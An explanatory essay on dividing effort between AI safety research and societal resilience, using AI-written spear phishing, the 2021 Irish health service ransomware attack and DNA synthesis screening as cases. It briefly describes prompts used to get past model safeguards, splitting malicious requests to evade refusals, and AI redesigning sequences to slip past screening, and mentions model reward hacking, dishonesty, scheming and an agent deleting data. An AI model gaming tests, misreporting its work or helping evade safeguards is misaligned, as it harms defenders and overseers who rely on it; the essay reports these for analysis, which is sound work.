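# Protecting infrastructure and institutions alongside AI safety research, and what AI developers should contribute

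## The question and the ideas it needs

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, honest and controllable, and on testing whether they are. Work on resilience strengthens the things AI could damage, such as software, power and water supply, hospitals, elections, public administration and banks. People who agree that AI could do serious harm still disagree about how to divide money and effort between the two, and about how much of the resilience work should be the responsibility of the companies that train AI models.

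A phishing attack on a hospital shows where each kind of work applies. Phishing means sending an email that tricks its reader into opening a malicious file or giving away a password; spear phishing tailors the email to one recipient. HC3, the US health department's cybersecurity centre, warned in *AI-Augmented Phishing and the Threat to the Health Sector* (2023) that data breaches and ransomware were the most common attacks on the health sector, and that both often begin with a phishing email. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for unlocking them. By May 2026 the American Hospital Association (2026) counted AI-generated or AI-assisted attacks among the year's top three cyber risks in health care.

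### From capability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) splits the path from an AI model to damage in the world into five steps, with spear phishing as the running example. The first is development, in which a company trains a model that writes fluent prose. The company need not intend any crime, since the skill that produces a good payroll notice also produces a good fake one. The second is diffusion, in which the model reaches people outside the company, through a paid service or as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The third is use, in which a criminal has the model read what a hospital's staff have posted about themselves and write each of them a plausible message. The fourth is the initial harm, which occurs if someone falls for the message and the criminal gets into the network. The fifth is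 the impact, which is whatever follows, such as encrypted records, cancelled operations and leaked files.

AI has already changed the third step. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested emails on 101 people. Ordinary scam emails from online databases got 12% of recipients to click, while emails by human experts and emails that a model wrote with no human help each got 54%. These percentages are rough because the sample was small, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested. But a study of 9,000 people at a university, cited in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), similarly found that model-written emails posing as internal mail worked as well as those by communications professionals. Much of the emails' effectiveness seems to come from personal detail.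 Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found model-written emails less suspicious the more personal they were (a rank correlation of −0.49), though rating an email in a study differs from opening one between patients.

The cost of an AI-written attack matters more than whether it matches an expert's work. Attackers used to choose between sending a crude message to a million people and a well-researched one to a handful. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) predicted that AI would ease this trade-off between scale and effect. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* estimated that this increases profitability by up to 50 times.

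A well-documented case that involved no AI illustrates the last two steps. On 16 March 2021 someone sent a phishing email to an employee of Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), whose network includes 54 acute hospitals. Two days later the employee opened the attached Excel file. According to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the HSE's board, the attacker then spent eight weeks inside the network, taking over administrator accounts, copying data and moving into seven hospitals, before setting off the ransomware at 1 a.m. on 14 May. The HSE switched off all its computer systems to contain the attack. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones, and many went back to pen and paper. The US health department, HHS, later put the encrypted share of the HSE's computer systems at 80%. Recovery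 took four months, and would probably have taken considerably longer if the attacker had not released the decryption key after six days.

A language model could write that first email today, and the rest of the attack would unfold the same way, because the weaknesses PwC listed were all in the organisation that received it. The antivirus software on the first infected machine had not been updated for more than a year. The network had almost no internal partitions. The organisation had over 130,000 staff but only about 15 people in cybersecurity roles, and it did not investigate several detections of the intruder. According to the law firm BLG (2022), one hospital and the Department of Health faced the same attacker but acted on their alerts, and kept the ransomware out by forcing password resets and changing their systems' settings.

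### Where each kind of work acts

Safety research bears mainly on development and diffusion. A developer can train its model to refuse requests for phishing emails, filter inputs and outputs, ban accounts that break its terms, or release a new model to a few users first. Bernardi and colleagues call such steps capability-modifying, because they change what an AI system can do or who can use it. Their weakness against phishing is that a good phishing email looks like an ordinary one, so a model that refuses everything a criminal might want will also refuse a lot of legitimate office work. Users can also get around these restrictions. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* describes a study in which carefully worded prompts got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which then wrote messages for 600 members of the British Parliament. Bernardi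 and colleagues also expect such restrictions to weaken over time, as training gets cheaper and more developers enter the field.

Resilience work acts on the three later steps. It overlaps a little with safety research. Testing a model before release is safety research, but hospitals can also use the results to learn what to prepare for. Besides phishing, Bernardi and colleagues consider the danger that people will hand decisions to AI until nobody can oversee them. They list work on making AI systems act as humans wish among society's defences against this, alongside audits and protection for whistleblowers.

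Their term for a step outside the AI system is adaptation: reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. One holds fixed what the models can do and who has them, and asks what else could change. The word comes from climate policy, where cutting emissions is mitigation and building flood defences is adaptation. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay for general readers, offers cars as a second precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept rising, thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. (The comparison is loose, since a crumple zone is a change to the car itself.)

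### Avoid, defend, remedy

Adaptive measures come in three kinds, one for each of the last three steps. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. For example, a hospital can take its staff directory off its public website so that an attacker has fewer names and addresses. Criminal penalties also work at this step, by deterring attackers.

Defence means stopping the emails from succeeding once they arrive. One example from Bernardi and colleagues is anti-phishing training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed a randomised trial from 2023 at UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system, which sent more than 19,500 employees roughly one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Employees who clicked landed on one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, on a plain error message. Training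 cut the average failure rate by only 2%, and over half of the staff clicked at least once during the trial. One reason is that people ignored the lesson, with more than half of the training sessions ending within ten seconds. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later simulated phishing email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier study of 14,000 employees over 15 months, found that this kind of training could even make people more susceptible.

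Making staff slightly warier does little to stop an attacker who can email all of them. In the San Diego trial, the median phishing simulation caught 10% of its recipients. If each of 50 employees independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Lowering each person's chance to 8% only reduces this to 98.5%. But having many staff also helps the defender, because one alert reader among the 50 is enough to warn the rest. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports exposed new phishing campaigns quickly, at a workload the company could manage.

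Remedy means assuming the attacker is already in and limiting the damage. A hospital, for example, can keep backups that ransomware cannot reach. The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, and PwC judged it highly likely that the HSE would have lost a significant amount of data without the attackers' decryption key. The HSE also had no ready list of which clinical systems to restore first, which slowed the early response.

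A measure's label depends on which event one treats as the initial harm. The password resets in Ireland count as remedy if the harm is the break-in, and as defence if it is the encryption. Bernardi and colleagues allow for this. They offer the scheme as an aid to thinking up measures, without claiming that any particular measure works, which is sensible given the training trial's results.

### What "resilience" means, and where the idea came from

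Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt through a repeated cycle of identifying and assessing a risk, finding and weighing possible responses, carrying them out and measuring the effect. Others use the word more widely. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring three things separately: vulnerability, the background conditions that leave a society open to harm; coping capacity, what it can do immediately after a shock; and adaptive capacity, the policies that lower the risk over the longer run. Describing the Irish case requires the wider sense of resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm (here, harm involving AI), because the HSE coped better than it had adapted. PwC praised the improvisation of HSE staff, who had recent practice from COVID-19, but also found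 security problems that managers had known about for years and barely reduced.

The idea predates the term "AI resilience". In 2018 Brundage and colleagues, 26 authors from universities, AI companies and civil-society groups, surveyed what criminals and states might do with AI. They distinguished this from AI safety, which they took to concern unintended harm, and wanted policymakers and computer-security specialists involved as well as AI researchers. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, made part of the task a branch of safety research. They divided the field's agenda into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety" ("external safety" in an earlier version), which meant reducing hazards in deployment. Bernardi and colleagues (2024) supplied the vocabulary of adaptation, and Gandhi and colleagues (2025), one of them at the British government's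 AI Security Institute, proposed a framework that tried to make it measurable. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. More than 50 experts gave her their views but could not fully agree on a definition. To a backup team, for instance, the term means restoring a system after an AI agent has deleted something it shouldn't have.

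### Who can act, and two separate questions

Four groups can act on the chain. Developers train the models and decide what they refuse and who gets them first. Deployers build the models into products for others, such as an email assistant for offices, and may be able to spot a customer who uses the assistant to write to ten thousand strangers. Operators run critical infrastructure, the services whose failure would endanger life or the economy. The HSE is such an operator under EU law. Operators are responsible for work such as partitioning a hospital network and testing its backups. Governments write and enforce the law, pay for public services, and help in an emergency, as Ireland's Defence Forces and National Cyber Security Centre did in 2021.

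The roles overlap. A hospital that puts a language model into its booking system is a deployer as well as an operator, and the government helps set a public hospital's security budget. In 2021 less than 1% of the HSE's budget was for information technology, about €200 million out of nearly €22 billion. PwC expected the repairs to cost a multiple of what the service was then spending in these areas.

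This raises two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a society should invest in both safety research and resilience, and in what proportion. The answer depends on how much harm a given sum prevents at each step of the chain, and on whether strength at one step can make up for weakness at another. The second is who should do or pay for the resilience work, which depends on who is able to, who profits from the models and who is already legally responsible. Someone can believe that hospitals badly need better defences and that the health ministry should provide them, or that developers should help pay for defences they lack the competence to build. The complaint that talk of resilience excuses developers is about the second question, so someone who makes it can still want hospitals to have better backups. Different parties can also do different parts of the work. An AI company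 cannot reorganise a hospital's network, but it is usually the first to know what its next model can do.

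## The view that safety research and resilience need each other

People who want both kinds of work usually start by arguing that restrictions on AI models have limits. An estimate from 2020 put the computing cost of training GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, at $4.6 million or more. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Bernardi and colleagues expect other capabilities to become cheaper and spread in the same way. A rule that applies above a fixed level of capability would cover a handful of companies at first, then ever smaller developers and perhaps, one day, private individuals, an expansion they consider impractical and undesirable. A rule for only the most capable models of the day might stay workable for longer, but it would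 let older capabilities spread, and society would still have to adapt to them.

Someone who has a model's trained parameters can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and parameters do leak. Llama's appeared online a week after Meta began giving the model to researchers on request. Some developers release models without safeguards because safeguards can make a product worse, and a country that requires safeguards cannot make developers elsewhere add them.

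Bernardi and colleagues also argue that restrictions block good uses of AI. Removing a model's knowledge of virology, or filtering out questions about it, may hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but it also hinders students, and scientists trying to cure diseases. A society with good defences against engineered pathogens could leave more of that knowledge in models and tolerate more open-weight models. They still want restrictions, but they object that efforts on the most advanced AI concentrate on restrictions and neglect adaptation. They cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. This is a precedent for splitting a budget, but it doesn't show what the right split for AI would be.

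Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), reached a similar view. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), his essay on the blog Windows on Theory, uses graphs drawn from his intuitions as of March 2026 rather than from data. He thought that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. The best news, in his view, was that models showed little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers could use some models to monitor others. The worst was that "society is not ready for AI" in biology, cybersecurity, the economy or the protection of democracy, and showed no signs of getting ready. Barak called this perhaps the best argument for pausing AI development, but he doubted that a pause was feasible or that governments would use the time well.

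*Resilience in the age of AI* describes a change of mind at OpenAI. Its author, Wojciech Zaremba, co-founded the company and writes for the OpenAI Foundation, which funds work on resilience. He says the early team believed that whether AI benefited society would depend mainly on solving the technical alignment problem. He now calls alignment critical but "only one part of the puzzle". He compares AI to fire and electricity. After Edison's first power station lit up part of Manhattan in 1882, electricity caused fires and electrocutions, and some cities debated whether to abandon it. Over the following decades, insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing bodies and a national electrical code made it safe. Zaremba thinks society has only years to do the same for AI, whereas the process took decades for electricity and millennia for fire.

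The analogy supports doing both, but it doesn't show what the ratio between them should be. Insulation and circuit breakers are changes to the electrical system itself, so they are closer to safety research, while fire departments are clearly resilience. Zaremba also counts the safety of AI models as one of four areas of resilience, alongside biology, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so money the foundation pledges to resilience may pay for alignment research.

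The most widely reviewed statement of the view comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that drew on over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries. They treat resilience as "defence in depth", which means combining several imperfect measures so that the failure of one is not a disaster. Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, they list extra login checks, partitioned networks, offline backups and incident reporting, much of which Ireland's health service lacked in 2021. But they call current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Routines for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not, and there is little concrete evidence on how well most measures work against AI in particular. Much of the support comes from other fields, such as disaster planning and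 public health, so the case for adding resilience as a further layer rests more on reasoning than on demonstrated results.

### What a second layer is worth

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to use an AI model for some attack, and the developer's safeguards miss 10% of them, or 100. If society's defences miss 10% of those 100, ten attacks succeed, or 1% of all attempts. Even mediocre defences that miss half of the 100 would halve the damage, with 50 attacks succeeding, or 5% of all attempts.

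In this example, improving one layer lowers the value of improving the other. Let s be the share of attempts that the safeguards miss, and d the share of those that society's defences also miss. The share that succeeds is s × d. Suppose the developer improves its safeguards so that s falls from 10% to 5%. If d is 50%, this prevents 25 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts. If d is 10%, it prevents only five, because the defences would have stopped most of the extra attempts that the safeguards now catch. Likewise, improving the defences prevents fewer attacks when the safeguards are stronger. Layers whose failures multiply in this way are partly what economists call substitutes.

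Bernardi and colleagues' argument about spreading capabilities depends on this. Outside defences become more valuable as restrictions become less effective. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 attempts move to a model with no safeguards, while d stays at 10%. The unguarded model now accounts for 30 successful attacks and the guarded one for seven. Perfect safeguards on the guarded model would prevent only those seven, whereas halving d would prevent more than 18.

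Two layers of defence that partly substitute for each other can both deserve money if each improvement costs more than the last. The easy fixes usually come first, so each halving of a layer's miss rate tends to cost more than the one before. Suppose the first halving in either layer costs $1 million, the next $2 million and the third $4 million. Spending $7 million on one layer pays for three halvings and cuts successful attacks to an eighth. Spending $6 million evenly across both pays for two halvings in each and cuts successful attacks to a sixteenth. If every halving in a layer cost the same, the best plan would be to spend everything on whichever layer was cheaper to improve. Rising costs seem likely for both safeguards and outside defences, although the evidence on outside defences is too thin to say how steeply they rise.

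The multiplication can also overstate how much the second layer protects. It should use the rate at which the defences miss attacks that have already beaten the safeguards, and such attacks probably come from more skilled people. If half of the 100 attacks that got through the safeguards came from groups the defences never stop, 55 would succeed rather than ten, even if the defences caught 90% of the others.

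### Where one makes the other work better

Economists call things complements when they raise each other's value. Bengio and colleagues give an example from New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when working trains would have made the airports more valuable. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work, so flights kept running late.

Safeguards and resilience are complements in this sense when safeguards provide time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company widens access to a new model step by step, because it gives society longer to adapt. If hospitals and software companies need six months to fix the weaknesses a model can exploit, a six-month delay could prevent most of the harm. The same delay would do almost no good if nobody fixed anything. Barak's doubt about a pause applies the same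 point to governments.

Defenders also need AI they can trust. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage companies to give defenders access to their best models, which could find and repair software flaws before less capable, widely available models can exploit them. Bengio and colleagues add that AI could rewrite old, vulnerable code in safer forms. Both uses depend on the model doing what it reports having done. Among the problems that Windows on Theory lists as unsolved are dishonesty and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. A model with that habit might make a security test pass while leaving the flaw in place. Progress on alignment would therefore make AI-assisted defence more useful. (It would not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Bengio and colleagues call that balance uncertain, and cite a study that finds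 attackers currently favoured in biology, with AI perhaps tilting the balance further.)

How much safety research and resilience need each other varies by threat. A model's refusal to write a scam email and a bank's ability to block the resulting payment are mostly substitutes, since either one stops the fraud. Someone who calls safety research and resilience "complementary" may only mean that both are useful, which is a weaker claim than that each needs the other.

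### Screening DNA orders

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a working example of a layer of protection outside the AI model. Laboratories routinely order DNA online by sending a sequence as text to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. An AI model can help with the text, but an attacker still needs the material. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that this is why researchers regard synthesis as the key chokepoint.

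To screen an order before shipping it, the company compares the requested DNA with known sequences of concern (stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins) and verifies that the customer is legitimate. If something looks wrong, staff can ask questions, refuse the order or alert the authorities. Records of past orders help investigators trace a threat that got through. In the scheme of Bernardi and colleagues, screening is a form of avoidance because it denies an attacker something the attack requires.

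Screening of DNA synthesis predates today's AI. DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary checks, and the US government first published guidance in 2010. In June 2026, heads of major AI companies joined AI sceptics, biologists and former White House officials in signing *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that GEN published. They asked Congress to make screening compulsory, and wrote that support for it "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

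Only 69 of more than 700 known providers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without advertising it (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, 2026). Yet the consortium, whose members commit to a common screening protocol, represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). Both can be true because large companies generally screen, including Chinese ones such as BGI, while smaller ones are inconsistent.

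The consortium's market share does little to stop an attacker who can choose a supplier. If companies with 90% of the market screened perfectly, a buyer who picked at random in proportion to sales would get through 10% of the time, but a buyer who knew which companies did not screen would get through every time. Zakaria and colleagues describe this with the "Swiss cheese" picture of safety, in which each layer is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. An attacker who can choose among suppliers lines them up on purpose. The miss rate in the two-layer calculation is then closer to the weakest supplier's than to the average.

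One response to gaps in screening is to conceal which companies have them. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy that a bad actor can't easily tell which companies would let an order through. A bad actor who had to choose a company at random would then have at least an 80% chance of choosing one that screens. Trying several companies would be risky, as long as companies report suspicious orders.

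Governments have moved slowly. Berman (2026) found in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that most states have no explicit screening requirement. Britain has voluntary guidance. The European Union is considering a binding law, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to pass in 2027. The United States issued a stricter policy on 5 November 2026, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, reviewed in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers or risk losing their funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A Senate bill would extend screening to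 all gene synthesis providers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

Wider coverage would still leave gaps. Screening works best on orders that resemble known threats, and AI tools can redesign a biological sequence so that it resembles them less. Large providers have updated their methods in response, with mixed results. Consortium membership does not guarantee effective screening either. In one test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 providers, including 12 of 13 consortium members, shipped material of concern to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, a DNA company executive therefore calls for both compulsory participation and better technology. The executive has a commercial interest in rules that bind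 competitors, but the test results support the call for better technology as much as the call for compulsory participation. In *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026) similarly call the existing checks essential but no longer sufficient alone.

Screening DNA orders can substitute for one AI safeguard and complement another. A model that refuses dangerous virology questions and a company that refuses dangerous orders may stop the same amateur, in which case the second refusal adds nothing. But AI tools for biological design can make dangerous orders harder to recognise, so limiting access to keep these tools from attackers helps screening catch more.

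### Whether doing both spreads effort too thin

Skilled people and money are limited, and the two-layer calculation gives this objection some support. If safeguards and outside defences are partly substitutes, a funder might prevent more harm by doing one well than by doing both badly.

Safety research and resilience compete for people less than they seem to, though. Someone who vets customers for a DNA company would not otherwise be studying reward hacking, and an alignment researcher would need years of retraining to run a hospital's network. Much resilience work is also worth doing for reasons unrelated to AI, so it can draw on other budgets. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays comments from the journal *Science* in which Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, called DNA screening one measure among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness,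 which would help in any pandemic, natural or engineered. A health ministry can pay for those without taking money from AI safety research.

Bengio and colleagues point out that known funding for resilience is small next to investment in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total for protecting societal systems. Private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024 alone, and OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. These figures suggest that the world could afford both safety research and resilience, but not that investors in AI would pay for either. The benefits of resilience spread across society, so each company or agency has reason to leave the cost to others. DNA companies already face this problem. Several screening tools are free, and studies in Britain and the EU found that the benefits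 of screening can exceed its costs, but a company that skips the checks can still undercut its competitors and deliver faster.

The objection is stronger where both kinds of work depend on the same scarce people or money. Few people understand the newest models well enough either to test them or to tell a power company what to prepare for. A foundation that funds model safety and cybersecurity from one programme has to choose which gets any extra money. Public agencies also have limited resources. The new US screening policy relies on the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening software, all "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that the institute has a lot to do in a short time and that its funding is uncertain.

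The sensible rule is to pay for whichever improvement prevents the most harm per dollar, and to check afterwards that it did. An argument for two layers does not justify paying for every measure labelled resilience. The phishing training in San Diego, for example, would have achieved little for the money. Zakaria and colleagues apply a similar rule to DNA screening. They would rather bring basic checks to companies that have none than demand the most advanced methods from everyone at once, because small providers that cannot meet a high standard may give up on screening.

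## The view that defending society should come first

Some people accept that AI needs several layers of protection but think the layers that defend society deserve most of the attention. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want governments to make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks from AI and to drop most attempts to limit who can have capable models. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves. All three see some use in safety research, so they differ from its advocates mainly over priorities.

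### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, however large its effects. They think many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society, and that both benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use. Because people can intervene at each step, Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than most about how fast capabilities advance.

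Their first doubt about model-level safeguards is that a model can lack the information needed to identify a malicious request. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), point out that the malicious part of a phishing email is the attachment or the linked page, which the model writing the email doesn't receive. An attacker can also divide the work into requests that each look innocent and keep the overall plan in their own code. A model with access to its users' search histories might detect malicious intent better, but this would break the basic security rule of giving each part of a system only the access it needs, and it would expose more personal data to theft. Malicious requests are also hard to identify in biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary science.

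They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think misuse is easier to catch afterwards than to prevent, because an investigator can look at hundreds of an account's requests together. They would change the purpose of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Because they think someone can always misuse a model, they want testers to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They would rather outsiders did this work, because a company that found its model could run a whole hacking campaign would have no way to fix that and would have to admit it was releasing the model anyway.

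The title of the 2024 essay claims more than its argument supports. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in its surroundings, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them. Refusals can't stop a patient attacker who disguises each request, because the model lacks the context to detect the attack. They can still stop careless attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that refusals create friction for casual ones. The value of that friction depends on how many attackers are casual, and they say researchers know strikingly little about how criminals use AI.

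They also expect AI to change the economy slowly. Companies must build products around a new method, people must learn to use them, and organisations must change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around the production line. Testing adds further delay where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant somebody had already spotted the problem. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

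### Why they prefer resilience to restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can put a useful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This undermines the usual way of comparing policies, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and another 0.1%, preventing it is worth a hundred times more to the first, and we can't tell from the evidence who is right. So they look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is correct.

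They argue that nonproliferation fails this test. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. It might help contain a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. But if AI stays controllable, nonproliferation leaves a powerful technology with a few companies. Many products would then depend on the same few models and share their flaws, much as the popularity of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s helped computer worms spread. A single failure, such as a leak, could also remove the protection at once, and society would not have prepared for it.

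They sort the resilience policies they prefer into four groups. One protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. Another builds the capacity to understand AI, through research on its risks, transparency rules for developers and technical expertise in government. A third provides direct defences, such as early-warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, and protection for whistleblowers. They call these three groups "no regret" policies because the measures would help whatever AI becomes. The last group includes open-weight releases, more competition and several regulators instead of one. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and admit that doing so could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Resilience is therefore only partly robust to uncertainty, since they support open-weight releases on the assumption that their view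 of AI is right.

People who hold this view think the same defences would protect against misaligned AI. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. People who expect AI to surpass any human team reply that no outside defence would hold against it.

### Speeding up defensive technology

Buterin calls his version d/acc. Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto* quotes the full form as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin set out the idea in late 2023 in his essay *My techno-optimism*, which he later discussed on the podcast 80,000 Hours. He thought places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, tend to be freer and better governed, and he asked which technologies would make the rest of the world more like them.

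He divided defences by what they protect. In the physical world, he separated large-scale protection, such as infrastructure that keeps working in a war, from protection against disease, such as air filters and faster vaccines. In the digital world, he divided threats by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They usually agree when someone breaks into a computer, and he called protection against this cyber defence. They often disagree about misleading claims, and there he wanted tools that put no central authority in charge of the truth. One of his examples was Community Notes on the social network X, which adds a correction to a post if users who normally disagree with each other rate it helpful. The movement has since widened. The programme for a November 2024 summit, preserved with Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), covers topics from biological defence to longevity.

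d/acc is a variety of differential technology development, a principle that Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) set out in *Differential Technology Development*. They argue that governments and funders should influence the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that increase risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. They name three kinds worth bringing forward: safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous; defensive technologies, which protect people from its effects; and substitutes, which offer similar benefits at lower risk, as solar power does for coal. The principle therefore covers AI safety research as well as resilience, and doesn't rank them. Buterin puts most of his weight on defence and adds the condition that it should not concentrate power.

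By January 2025 Buterin had also added ways to restrain AI. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025), he proposed legal liability for users, deployers and developers. If liability proved too weak, his fallback was a worldwide "soft pause" built into industrial hardware, which could cut available computing power by 90–99%. A pause is useful only if defences might fall behind, so even d/acc's founder does not rely on acceleration alone.

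The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed concrete projects in the same spirit in *The Launch Sequence* (2025). One of them, the Great Refactor, would use AI to translate widely used open-source software from older programming languages such as C into Rust, with a target of 100 million lines of code by 2030. In C, a small mistake in handling the computer's memory can let an attacker take over the program, and Rust automatically rules out most such mistakes. Another project would sequence the genetic material in environmental samples to detect new pathogens early. The collection also includes plans to protect AI models from theft by foreign states and to find harmful behaviour hidden inside them, so it does not treat defending society as separate from securing AI. Projects like these are easier to judge than a philosophy, since anyone can check in 2030 how much code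 the Great Refactor has translated and whether it still works.

### Slow adoption and fast attackers

By May 2026 the broad American economy looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor had expected. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson disagreed with them about safety but accepted their view of the labour market. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. But figures for a whole economy can hide losses among particular groups of workers, and a few years of data cannot confirm a forecast about decades.

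Some of their evidence for slow adoption is also ageing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) noted that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the models were released. They also cited a survey in which the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. Those numbers predate at least another year of rapid change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan said that software engineers and AI researchers were having to work out how to adapt before other professions.

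In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) concede that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption by organisations, but say their argument about misuse rests on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. Slow adoption affects that balance too. A criminal can start using a new model tonight, while a hospital may need a budget, a contract and trained staff before it can use the same model to check its network. The delays that protect workers from sudden automation can therefore put defenders at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In 2025 they wrote that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favour defenders, but a year later they wrote that AI might upset the balance, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

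Thompson thinks AI's risks are abnormal because it can develop abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and he leans towards extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling models that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such action punishes companies for harms that others might cause, and that governments have overreached this way before. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software, which online banking later came to depend on. Controls on nuclear weapons could focus on enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor also think rival states can match the best models within months.

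They now see some value in testing models before release and temporarily limiting access because this gives defenders time to prepare, which is also why Bernardi and colleagues favour staged release. Restrictions therefore have a larger role than the flat rejection of nonproliferation in 2025 suggested.

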